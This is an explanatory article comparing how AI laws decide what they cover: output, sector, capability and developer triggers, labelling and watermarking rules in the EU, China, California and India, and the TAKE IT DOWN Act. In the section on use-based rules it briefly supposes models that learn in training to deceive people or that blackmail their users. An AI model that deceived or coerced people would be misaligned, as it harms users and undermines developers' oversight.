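# Regulating AI by Type of Output, by Sector or by Capability

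## What decides whether an AI law applies

AI regulation is the law governing how companies, public bodies and individuals build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of it is new. US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. AI laws cover very different subjects. Some deal with faked campaign videos, some with software that ranks job applicants, and a few with models that might help somebody make a biological weapon.

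Each of these laws has a trigger, a test that decides which systems, models, uses or companies the law covers. A bad trigger can undermine an otherwise well-drafted law, because strict duties achieve little if they don't apply to the system that causes the damage.

Lawmakers apply AI laws to something narrower than AI as a whole, and they have chosen very different criteria. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, which he later revised, compared popular definitions of AI with what European and American law requires of a legal term. He found them vague and far too broad. Many of them cover a program that plays board games, which needs no regulation. The EU's 2021 proposal for an AI Act did define AI, but Schuett called the definition an "empty shell". The substance was in two annexes, one listing techniques and the other listing high-risk applications.

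### The parts of a rule

Any rule on AI has four parts: the trigger, the person who must act, what that person must do, and the authority that enforces it. One example is California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, reproduced in AGORA's public database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The trigger is the amount of computation used to train a model, which must exceed 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The duties fall on whoever trained the model or has started to. These developers must publish a report with each new release and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The biggest developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The state's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties.

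A legislature can change one part of an AI law and leave the others alone. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 53, with a cost condition that legislators added later, but imposed heavier duties. Developers would have owed a duty of reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and the Attorney General could have sought damages when they failed (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). The governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Saying that a law "regulates models" describes its trigger but not its duties, which might be to obtain a licence or to publish a web page.

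### The triggers

Whether an output-based rule applies depends on what a system produces, such as images, voice recordings, text or code. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, covers systems that generate images, video or audio. It requires their developers to build in watermarks and records of origin, regardless of who requests the content or why.

A sector-based rule applies when somebody uses an AI system in a particular field or decision. Many people call this "use-based" regulation. Colorado's AI Act, passed in May 2024, covers systems that play a substantial part in decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing, and requires reasonable care against discrimination. It could cover a crude scoring program but not the most powerful chatbot, if nobody uses the chatbot to help make such decisions. Uses that a law singles out for extra safeguards are called high-risk uses.

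A capability-based rule applies to a model because of how powerful it is. Authorities can measure that directly, with tests, or indirectly, by training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train the model. SB 53 uses a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs. It covers only foundation models, the American term for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products.

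A developer-based rule applies because of facts about the company, such as its revenue or research spending. SB 53 also includes such a rule, as its heaviest duties fall only on developers that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Schuett sorted the triggers for AI laws by technique, application and capability, and rated capabilities well for precision. His examples were abilities that a system either has or lacks, such as moving objects or making decisions without a human. He doubted that anyone could write a workable legal definition of general intelligence. Laws on frontier models (the most advanced ones) target something much closer to general intelligence than to the ability to move objects, so his favorable rating does not apply to them.

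### Three yardsticks

Suppose that 1,000 AI systems are on the market and 20 of them do harm, all to the same degree. A rule covers 60 systems, 12 of them harmful. The eight harmful systems that its trigger leaves out are the rule's coverage gap, and they account for 40% of the harm. The rule also covers 48 harmless systems, so 80% of the systems it covers didn't need regulating. Lawmakers can usually improve one figure by worsening the other. A wider rule that covered 200 systems might include 18 of the 20 harmful ones and shrink the gap to 10%, but 91% of the systems it covered would be harmless.

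The assumption of equal harm matters a good deal. If one of the eight missed systems did as much damage as the other 19 harmful systems combined, the original rule would miss about 68% of the harm while still catching the same 60 systems. Arguments about catastrophic risk often depend on whether such a system exists.

Evasion means changing a product, its description or its development so that the trigger no longer applies while the risk remains. If the makers of five of the 12 harmful systems covered by the rule reword their brochures to escape it, the rule covers only seven harmful systems and the coverage gap grows to 65%, even though the five systems are no safer than before.

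Administrability is how cheaply and reliably companies and authorities can tell whether the trigger applies. The owners of all 1,000 systems have to find out whether they are covered, even though 940 are not. At $5,000 of legal advice per system, checking costs $5 million, not including the cost of fixing any systems. A trigger that most owners can rule out at a glance avoids nearly all of that expense.

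California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can know before training begins that the law will cover them, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, proposed additional criteria, including how closely a law's trigger tracks risk and how hard it is to game. These criteria can conflict. Arnold and Bernardo consider training compute clear and difficult to circumvent, but less closely tied to risk than a model's actual capabilities, which are harder to define and measure.

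### How the choice arose

The EU initially approached AI regulation by use. The European Commission's 2021 proposal banned a few uses, put strict rules on a list of high-risk ones and asked for transparency in some others. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) traces how the law developed from there. The Commission estimated that high-risk applications would make up no more than 5% to 15% of the total, partly to answer critics who feared overregulation. Under the proposal, a company that supplied a model for somebody else's product only had to cooperate with that product's maker. This was reasonable for the models the Commission mostly had in mind, which did one job, such as classifying images.

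General-purpose models did not fit the scheme, and the governments of the member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, could not agree on how to handle them. Slovenia, which chaired the talks in late 2021, left them out. France, the next chair, gave them a title of their own. On 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the Council adopted a position that covered them only through high-risk uses. But a model's provider (the party that develops it and puts it on the market) could avoid the rules by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

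The European Parliament was slower, so it had time to take ChatGPT into account. In June 2023 it voted to put duties on foundation models themselves. The political deal of 8 December 2023 created a separate regime for general-purpose models, with additional obligations for the most capable, which were presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Since then, some of the AI Act's rules have depended on how AI is used and others on the model itself. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) regard the compute thresholds as a significant move away from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technical design over another. Their paper, *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, came from a think tank project that Amazon and Microsoft supported.

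China's regulators wrote rules for one AI technology at a time. Their rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, those on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and other synthetic media) in January 2023, and those on generative AI services for the public in August 2023. They therefore didn't need a general test for when the rules apply, but the rules overlap, since one app can recommend videos, generate them and chat about them.

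### Uses or models

Supporters of use-based rules in the United States have a slogan, "regulate uses, not models". Their reasoning is that harm depends on context. A model drafting a product review would write the same words for a happy customer and a spammer, so it cannot distinguish between them. The Institute for Law & AI compares a model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on what people do with it. Rules on the model may also backfire. According to the summary in *How should AI be regulated?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that determined people can get around a model's safeguards, while the same safeguards discourage people with good uses for it. During the EU negotiations, a writer in Tech Policy Press similarly objected that a developer can improve its model in general but cannot guarantee that it will work well and without bias in every product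 later built on it.

Rules on applications are also easier to enforce when a model comes from abroad. A national rule on training does not reach a developer in another country, and once that developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone anywhere can run a copy. Regulators can much more easily reach the bank or hospital that uses the copy, which has premises, paying customers and often a licence to lose. Jeremy Howard wrote in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that rules on applications can also make the people most responsible for a harm directly liable for it.

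In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) presented the position of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology startups. He argued that the law punishes people who hurt others with hammers without dictating how hammers are made. Fraud and discrimination are already illegal with or without AI, so he thinks governments should spend their money enforcing those laws. In his view, complicated rules on building models would mostly help large companies, which can afford the lawyers.

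Regulating use works well for fraud but badly where there is no use for the law to attach to. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that some of the most worrying traits, such as a tendency to deceive, would arise while a model is still in training. A developer might also run a powerful model only inside its own offices, or let a thief copy it, before any customer uses it. SB 53 covers these cases by extending its definition of catastrophic risk to a model's development and storage, and by requiring the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Users can seldom detect what training has put into a model, and a duty on the user makes no sense if the danger is that the model will blackmail that user.

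Other dangers affect many sectors at once. A model that is very good at breaking into computers matters to banks, power companies and hospitals, and each sector's regulator would see only part of the problem. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, whose testimony is on openparliament.ca, said that nobody could count the uses of a system like ChatGPT, and that regulating it use by use would be a "losing game of whac-a-mole". He limited this argument to the more extreme risks, where it is strongest.

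The hammer analogy also ignores products that governments regulate before anyone uses them. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention pharmaceuticals, where the rules apply to each drug. Punishment after the event is a poor remedy for irreversible harm, but the Institute for Law & AI concedes that rules made in advance depend on someone predicting the harm, who may make them too broad.

Rules on how AI is used are not always lighter than rules on models. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators were considering until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments wherever AI had a material effect on access to things like jobs or insurance. On their reading, an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed one, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advert. Perault's worry about startups depends on which companies a model rule covers,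 and a rule that applied only above $500 million in revenue would cover few startups.

Critics of regulating models and critics of regulating uses both argue that nobody can foresee everything a general-purpose model will do. A commentary in Fortune (2026) opposed certifying models before release because no test can cover tools that do not exist yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose lists of regulated uses because legislators would have to draw them up in advance. Since the problem affects both approaches, it doesn't show which is better. It is more useful to ask who could have prevented a given harm. For a biased loan decision, that is usually the bank. For a model that learned in training to deceive people, it can only be the developer. For frontier AI, Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate companies, with neither models nor uses as the main trigger for the law.

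The US government has not settled what should decide whether an AI law applies. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* recounts at least two failed attempts in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. After those attempts, in March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development and leave AI applications to existing sector regulators. But by September, Senate negotiators wanted a federal power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

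The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June, tried to write the distinction between development and use into law. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but leave alone those on use or deployment. One sponsor's office listed part of California's watermark law among the state rules that would be overridden. The distinction was immediately hard to apply there, because the public encounters watermarks in the output, but the developer has to build them in.

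## Labelling laws and the kinds of output they cover

Labelling laws are output-based rules that require somebody to disclose that AI made or altered a piece of content. The European Union, China, California and India all have such laws. They differ on whether text counts, who has to attach the label, and whether the label must be noticeable to people or only detectable by software.

A label that people can see or hear, such as the letters "AI" on a picture or a spoken notice at the start of a recording, warns the audience straight away. A machine-readable mark sits inside the file, where only software can find it. Platforms and newsrooms can use it to check a file that arrives without a label.

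### How marking works

The simplest mark is metadata, information attached to a file, such as the date and camera model in a photograph. The provider of an image generator can record there that the picture is synthetic and sign the entry cryptographically, so that anyone can check who wrote it and whether it has changed since. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Signed metadata rarely leads to real content being identified as synthetic, but it is stored alongside the content and can be lost when a file passes between services.

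A watermark is part of the content itself. In a picture, it is a pattern of pixel changes too small for people to see. It is harder to lose than metadata, though people can still remove it. Finding it takes a detector built for that watermark.

Providers can also keep a log of their outputs and search it when somebody asks about a particular text or image. The log is separate from the file, so nobody can remove it by altering the file. This reduces customers' privacy, because the company has to store what they generated.

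Text is much harder to watermark than pictures. An image has millions of pixel values that can shift slightly without anyone noticing, but a sentence has only its words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) set out the standard method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model picks each word, a secret key and the preceding word divide the vocabulary at random into a favoured part and the rest. The model then gets a small push towards the favoured words. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can go through the finished text, repeat the division at each word and count how many favoured words turn up. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The arithmetic is the same.)

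If the favoured part is a share γ of the vocabulary, and g of the T words in a text are favoured, the detection score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Ordinary writing should contain about γT favoured words, so the numerator is the surplus. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance. If γ = 0.5 and 130 words of a 200-word text are favoured, the expected count is 100, the standard deviation is about 7.1, and z is 4.2. An unmarked text would score that high about once in 90,000 times. If 16 words of a 25-word text are favoured, the expected count is 12.5, the standard deviation is 2.5, and z is only 1.4. The share of favoured words is almost the same in both texts, 65% and 64%, but about one unmarked 25-word text in nine would contain 16 or more favoured words by chance.

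With the share of favoured words fixed at 65%, z equals 0.3√T, where T is the number of words, so a text needs about 178 words to reach 4, a common threshold. A 25-word text would need 23 favoured words, and favouring them that strongly would spoil the writing. Lowering the threshold to 1.4 would wrongly flag one human author in nine. Even a threshold of 4 would wrongly flag around 300 in every 10 million human-written texts.

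Software code is hard to watermark because it leaves the model few choices. A novelist can usually pick among several words, but a programmer's next symbol often has to be a particular bracket or variable name. Suppose a program has 200 tokens and the model has a real choice in only 80 of them. The 120 fixed tokens will include about 60 favoured ones by chance, and the 80 free ones will include about 52 if the push again produces 65%. The total of 112 gives a z of 1.7, and the program would have to run to about 1,100 tokens for z to reach 4. A harder push could break the program, and programmers tend to edit generated code and mix it with their own.

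### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act contains four transparency duties, two of which apply to particular kinds of output. Under Article 50(2), providers must put machine-readable marks in synthetic audio, images, video and text and make the content detectable as artificial. Under Article 50(4), deployers must visibly disclose deepfakes and some published text. The other two duties cover chatbots, which must make clear that they are machines, and systems that read emotions or sort people by biometric traits. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the fullest account of the duties' scope. The Commission approved them on 20 July, 13 days before the duties took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice may interpret the law differently.

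One picture can trigger both output duties. If an advertising agency uses an image generator to show a celebrity holding a handbag, the generator's provider must put the hidden mark in the file and the agency must add a visible label. The agency can't rely on the hidden mark, because viewers would need software to find it.

The marking duty has exceptions for standard editing and for systems that do not substantially alter the user's input. According to the European Commission, spelling correction, noise removal, transcription, translation and colouring a black-and-white photograph need no mark. Summarising a text, rewriting it in a new style or adding a person to a photograph requires one. One odd result is that a provider need not mark a machine translation, in which the AI chooses every word, but must mark a summary of the customer's own report. Systems authorised by law to detect or prosecute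 crime are also exempt.

The EU AI Act defines a deepfake broadly, as image, audio or video content that resembles "existing" people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely seem authentic or truthful. The European Commission takes "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of an invented person can be a deepfake, as can a picture that makes a product look better than it is. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not one, because nobody would believe it. Deployers have to consider their likely audience, including children and elderly people if they will probably see the content. The intention to deceive is irrelevant. A company therefore can't identify a deepfake from the file alone, which makes this rule much harder to administer than one based on a list of file types.

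The duty is lighter for films, satire and other evidently creative works, whose makers must still disclose a deepfake but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission gives a film with a digital copy of a dead actor as an example that qualifies, and a teleshopping-style video with simulated customers as one that does not.

Article 50(4) covers AI-generated text only when somebody publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. A newspaper's automated summary of a council decision needs a label, as does a weather institute's AI-written storm warning on social media, but a fantasy novel or a private letter does not. The label is unnecessary if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission expects that review to include fact-checking, not just a quick grammar check.

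The review exception is an obvious way to evade the labelling requirement. *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, points out that companies following the EU's code of practice must name the responsible editor and document their review procedures, but need not record each review. A website could therefore appoint an editor, write a procedure and publish unlabelled AI articles that nobody had reviewed. An authority would have little paperwork to help it check whether anyone had read a particular article.

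Two large groups have no duties under Article 50(4). People who use AI for purely personal purposes are not deployers, so a private person who makes a deepfake for fun need not label it. Platforms that only distribute other people's content are not deployers either, though the Commission encourages them to preserve the marks. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce the systemic risks they create, and lists prominent marking of deceptive images, audio and video among the possible measures. That measure applies to fakes made with or without AI.

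Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a regulation of 8 July that amended the AI Act, gave generators on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. It gave no extra time for chatbots or deepfakes, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes. Content generated before August does not need to be marked, but old AI-written text on public matters needs a label if published after 2 August.

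Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €100 billion in turnover, the maximum is €3 billion. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with €2 million in turnover risks at most €60,000.

### The code of practice, short text and software

The AI Act requires marking methods that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible, but does not specify which methods to use. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) gives instructions for meeting this requirement. Independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office wrote the code, and companies can choose whether to sign it.

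Signatories mark images, audio, video and text in document files such as PDFs with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. One layer of marking is enough for a generator sealed inside a product, such as a car's navigation system. Logging is optional, and Bontcheva and colleagues do not consider it sufficient by itself. They also rejected, for now, software that guesses from style or other traces whether an unmarked file is synthetic, because such tools were not mature enough to meet the legal standard.

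In the first draft, which the European Commission (2025) published in December, the drafters listed software code and very short texts among the problems they still wanted advice on. They eventually chose a different solution for each.

Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, can't carry metadata, so the watermark is the only layer of marking. Bontcheva and colleagues require one only above 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, because watermarks in shorter text often can't reach even basic reliability. The detection formula gave a similar length, 178 words, although real watermarks vary in strength. They expect the limit to fall as methods improve.

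The Commission's guidelines exclude code from the marking duty in Article 50(2), including programs, scripts, configuration files and the plain-language comments inside a program. The Commission reasoned that the duty exists to help people tell synthetic content from human work, and that source code is meant for computers to read, not people. The exclusion doesn't depend on whether marking is feasible, so a better watermark for code would not bring it within the rule. The reasoning is a little strained, since programmers read code routinely and sometimes want to know who wrote it. But a label wouldn't show whether a program is dangerous, and other kinds of rule have to address that.

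The guidelines and the code of practice differ slightly on short text. The European Commission's guidelines exclude only very short sequences, such as single words, captions and labels, from the marking duty. An 80-word social media post is longer, so it appears to fall within the duty, but a company that signed the code need not watermark it, even if its system writes thousands of such posts for customers. A deployer that publishes such a post to inform the public about a flood must still label it visibly unless somebody has reviewed it.

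Signatories also have to offer free tools for detecting their marks, except that companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very heavy use of a detector that is expensive to run. For text, signatories may restrict the detector to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and the authorities, which would leave the public unable to use it to check a suspicious letter. The restriction is allowed because lay users might put too much trust in a weak result.

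These tools recognise only their own provider's marks. The IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news media, noted that fact-checkers have to upload an image by hand to each company's system. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, for instance through a shared detector or a public signpost in the file that shows which detector to use.

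### China, California and India

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, along with a mandatory technical standard. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Services whose output could pass for human work, such as chatbots, voice cloning and face swapping, must add a visible label. In an article, this can be a line of text at the beginning, middle or end. In a recording, it can be a spoken notice or a sound signal. Providers must also add a hidden label to each file's metadata, with their name or code and a reference number. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

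Chinese platforms must check for these labels. If a platform finds the hidden label, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no label but the uploader declares the content synthetic, it must mark the content as possibly AI-generated. If it finds neither a label nor a declaration but detects other traces of AI, it must mark the content as suspected AI-generated content. Users who post synthetic content must declare it. A customer can ask for a version without the visible label, but must then accept responsibility for labelling it. The provider must keep records of who received that version for at least six months. The measures leave penalties to existing laws.

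California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to AI generators with more than one million monthly visitors or users. Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in every generated image, video and audio file, giving, as far as feasible, the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer users the option of a visible label and a free detection tool. The law does not cover text, or products that supply only games, films, television or similar content that users don't generate themselves. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so a violation that lasts a year costs about $1.8 million, much less than the EU's maximum fine for a large company.

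AB 853, a California law of October 2025, moved the Act's start from January to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. It also extended the duties to other companies. From 1 January 2027, social media platforms, search engines and similar services with more than two million monthly users must detect standard provenance data, tell users when it is present and not knowingly remove it. Websites that host generators for download must not knowingly offer one that leaves out the required disclosures. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must let buyers add a record of origin to the photographs and recordings they make.

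India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026, with effect from 20 February. The amended rules cover audio and visual content depicting a person or event so realistically that people are likely to think it genuine. Services that let users create such content must add a prominent label, or a spoken notice at the start of a recording, and must embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier where feasible. The October 2025 draft would have required the label to fill at least 10% of the picture, or the first 10% of a recording's running time, but the final rules dropped this. Routine editing, translation and the ordinary preparation of documents are exempt.

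Social media companies with at least five million registered users in India must also ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, check the answers by technical means and label synthetic content. There is no fixed fine, but a company that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic content through can lose its legal immunity for what its users post. Having to answer for those posts in court could cost it far more than a fine.

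| Output | EU | China | California | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Hidden mark, but code signatories may omit it under 200 tokens; visible label on unreviewed public-interest text | Visible label if it could pass for human writing; metadata in files | Not covered | Not covered |
| Image | Hidden mark; visible label on deepfakes | Visible label if it could mislead; metadata | Hidden mark; visible label if the user chooses | Visible label and metadata if it seems real |
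| Audio | Hidden mark; audible notice on deepfakes | Spoken notice or sound signal if it could mislead; metadata | Hidden mark; audible label if the user chooses | Spoken notice and metadata if it seems real |
| Video | Hidden mark; visible label on deepfakes | Visible label if it could mislead; metadata | Hidden mark; visible label if the user chooses | Visible label and metadata if it seems real |
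| Software code | Excluded by the Commission's guidelines | Not named | Not covered | Not covered |

Labelling laws can treat the same lie differently depending on whether it is written or spoken. Suppose a shop has a popular chatbot write a 90-word review by a satisfied customer who does not exist, and posts it online. Under the EU's code of practice, the chatbot's provider need not watermark the review because it is only about 120 tokens long, and the shop would not usually have to disclose that it is AI-generated because product reviews are not usually a matter of public interest. California and India have no labelling rule for text at all. China requires the shop to declare that the review is synthetic. If the shop has a cloned voice read the same words aloud, all four sets of rules are likely to apply. Anyone who wants to avoid a label in the EU, California or India can therefore use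 text instead of audio, even though the deception and the harm to the buyer are the same. Consumer law still forbids fake reviews in either form.

California and India have reasons for leaving text out of their labelling laws. Marks on text are unreliable, much AI-assisted writing is harmless, and people would soon ignore labels if every polished email carried one. But the exclusion leaves a large gap, since fake reviews, scam messages and mass-produced political comments are mostly text.

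### Whether companies comply

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content and Implications under the EU AI Act*, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) examined 50 widely used image-generating systems. They found adequate machine-readable marking in 19 (38%) and visible labelling of deepfakes in nine (18%). The first figure matters more for the law, because the EU requires providers to mark output and deployers to label deepfakes visibly. They did this work more than a year before Article 50 applied, so the results show voluntary practice rather than compliance with the law.

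Hidden marks achieve little if platforms ignore them. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and found that the platforms correctly labelled only about 30%. Indicator had made some of the unlabelled posts with the platforms' own generators, so technical difficulty is an unlikely explanation for those missing labels. That October, Washington Post reporters uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora, with C2PA metadata, to eight platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description. A test of one video can't establish a labelling rate, but the result is consistent with Indicator's.

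Platforms had already promised better labelling than Indicator's audit found. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, dates Meta's approach to labelling AI content to February 2024, more than a year before the audit. YouTube has since tightened its practice. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising, YouTube moved its AI labels to more prominent places in May 2026 and now adds a label automatically when it detects C2PA metadata or Google's SynthID watermark.

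The list of signatories to the code of practice, which the European Commission (2026) last updated on 18 November, is a more recent indication of companies' intentions. Of the 266 organisations listed, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, including 56 that signed both. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed as providers, as did Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's code for general-purpose models in 2025. The image generator Midjourney, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, are not on the list.

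A company that isn't on the list may still mark its content. Google, for example, names ElevenLabs as a partner in adopting SynthID. But a non-signatory has to prove that its own methods are adequate, and the European Commission says that different national authorities will judge this case by case. For a signatory, the question is whether it has followed the code, which is much easier to check.

Google signed with reservations. It warned that clear information would be harder to find if overlapping AI labels and legal notices flooded the internet, PPC Land reported. The company has an interest in fewer rules, but the worry is reasonable. A label's design affects how well it works. In user tests for the EU's official icon, versions with an explicit word such as "modified" were significantly clearer than the others, according to Freshfields.

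### Honest users and deceivers

Critics of labelling laws object that only honest people will label their content. This is largely right for labels that depend on the user. A fraudster who clones a daughter's voice to ask her father for money is already committing a serious crime, and won't start the call with a notice just because Article 50(4) requires one. Asking uploaders to declare synthetic content, as China and India do, has the same weakness.

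A hidden mark doesn't depend on the user's honesty. If the fraudster makes a fake video with a large company's generator, the file carries the mark whether or not he wants it, and a platform can read it and label the video. The law then needs the cooperation of providers and platforms, which are few, well known and rich enough to fine. This trigger is easier to test than most in AI law, because an authority can check on these companies without finding any fraudsters. It can generate some images and look for the marks, much as Rijsbosch and colleagues did with 50 systems, or upload marked files and see what the platform shows, as Indicator did.

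The reply is weakest for people who do not use a large provider. Anyone can run an openly published model on their own computer, where the provider cannot ensure that marks stay in place. Article 50 applies to open-source generators too, but Bontcheva and colleagues ask the makers of these generators only to warn users in the documentation against removing the marks. From 2027, California's rule for websites that host such generators will put some pressure on distribution, but only on sites that California can reach. A determined group with technical skill will get around all four laws, but many deceivers are neither skilled nor determined and use whatever app is popular.

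The EU's labelling rules have a gap for platforms. Article 50 requires providers to mark AI output, but it doesn't require anyone to check for the marks and show the result to the public. The EU relies on the Digital Services Act to get the largest platforms to do this and only encourages the rest. China requires platforms to check for marks, and California will from January.

Partial labelling can also mislead. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that when some false headlines carried warnings, people rated false headlines without warnings as more accurate. If AI labels have the same effect, labelling some AI-generated content will make unlabelled fakes slightly more convincing. China's categories of "possibly" and "suspected" AI-generated content reduce the problem slightly, because they let a platform express doubt about an unmarked file.

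California's rule for cameras and phones helps people prove that a photograph is real. Viewers can then look for evidence of authenticity, so it matters less if deceivers refuse to label their fakes. The rule will take years to work, if it works at all, because most cameras in use in 2028 will be older than the rule. Until they are replaced, a missing signature will usually mean only that a photograph was taken with an older device.

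## Rules on harmful outputs: intimate images, malicious code and biological sequences

A label does little for somebody whose face appears in a fake nude picture, because the picture humiliates her even if everyone who sees it knows that software made it. Lawmakers have gone further than labels for outputs like this. Some laws punish whoever publishes the harmful item or require websites to take it down, while others forbid companies to supply software that makes such items.

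Laws on items and laws on tools are both output-based rules, but a law on items usually has no effect until the item exists and somebody has found it. A law on tools applies earlier, but authorities then have to judge a program that may make thousands of harmless pictures for every abusive one.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

In the United States, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) regulates nonconsensual intimate images themselves. The Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, creates new crimes for individuals and requires websites to remove such images.

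The Act defines a digital forgery as an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with AI or any other software, that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole could not distinguish from an authentic one. This covers images edited in Photoshop as well as those made with an AI app. Publishing a forgery of an adult online is a crime if that person did not consent to its publication and had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting, and the image is not a matter of public concern. The publisher must also have intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a child and the publisher meant to humiliate the child or arouse somebody. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime, but making one and keeping it is not an offence under the Act.

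The words "viewed as a whole" may give offenders a defence. Someone who stamps "made with AI" across a realistic fake could argue that no reasonable viewer would take it for an authentic photograph. If that argument succeeded, the label would protect the offender without helping the victim.

The removal duty avoids this problem because it covers any intimate image published without the person's consent, real or fake. The victim sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that she did not consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". A cropped copy is arguably not identical, so an abuser who keeps posting altered copies could force the victim to file a new request for each one.

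Platforms have a strong incentive to remove too much. The maximum civil penalty for ignoring a valid request is $53,088, and the Act protects a platform that removes lawful material in good faith. If a moderator is 95% sure that a request is bogus, leaving the image up still has an expected cost of up to about $2,650 (5% of $53,088), while taking it down costs almost nothing. The Act gives the person who posted the image no right of reply and sets no penalty for false requests. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the removal duty may reach more content than the criminal offences do. The text supports this, since that duty has no exception for matters of public concern.

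Removal also comes late, because a victim has to discover the picture before she can report it, and classmates or colleagues may have saved it by then. The Act gives her no express right to sue the person who made it, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, published by NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general.

### Enforcement since May 2026

Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this requirement. That month the FTC (2026) reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of the requirement. It also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude.

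The letters to the nudify companies show that a law about individual images is an awkward fit for a tool that makes them. The FTC treated the companies' sites as platforms that had failed to give victims a way to request removal. It did not accuse them of violating the removal duty by making the images, because the duty doesn't cover that. Under this theory, a nudify site could comply by providing a working complaints form and handling requests promptly.

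Prosecutors have pursued people who publish intimate images. Cole (2026) reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that James Strahler, an Ohio man and the first person convicted under the Act, received a 15-year sentence in September 2026. He had created more than 700 images and posted them to a site devoted to child sexual abuse. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child abuse. The Act's maximum is three years per offence, so those other crimes probably account for most of the sentence.

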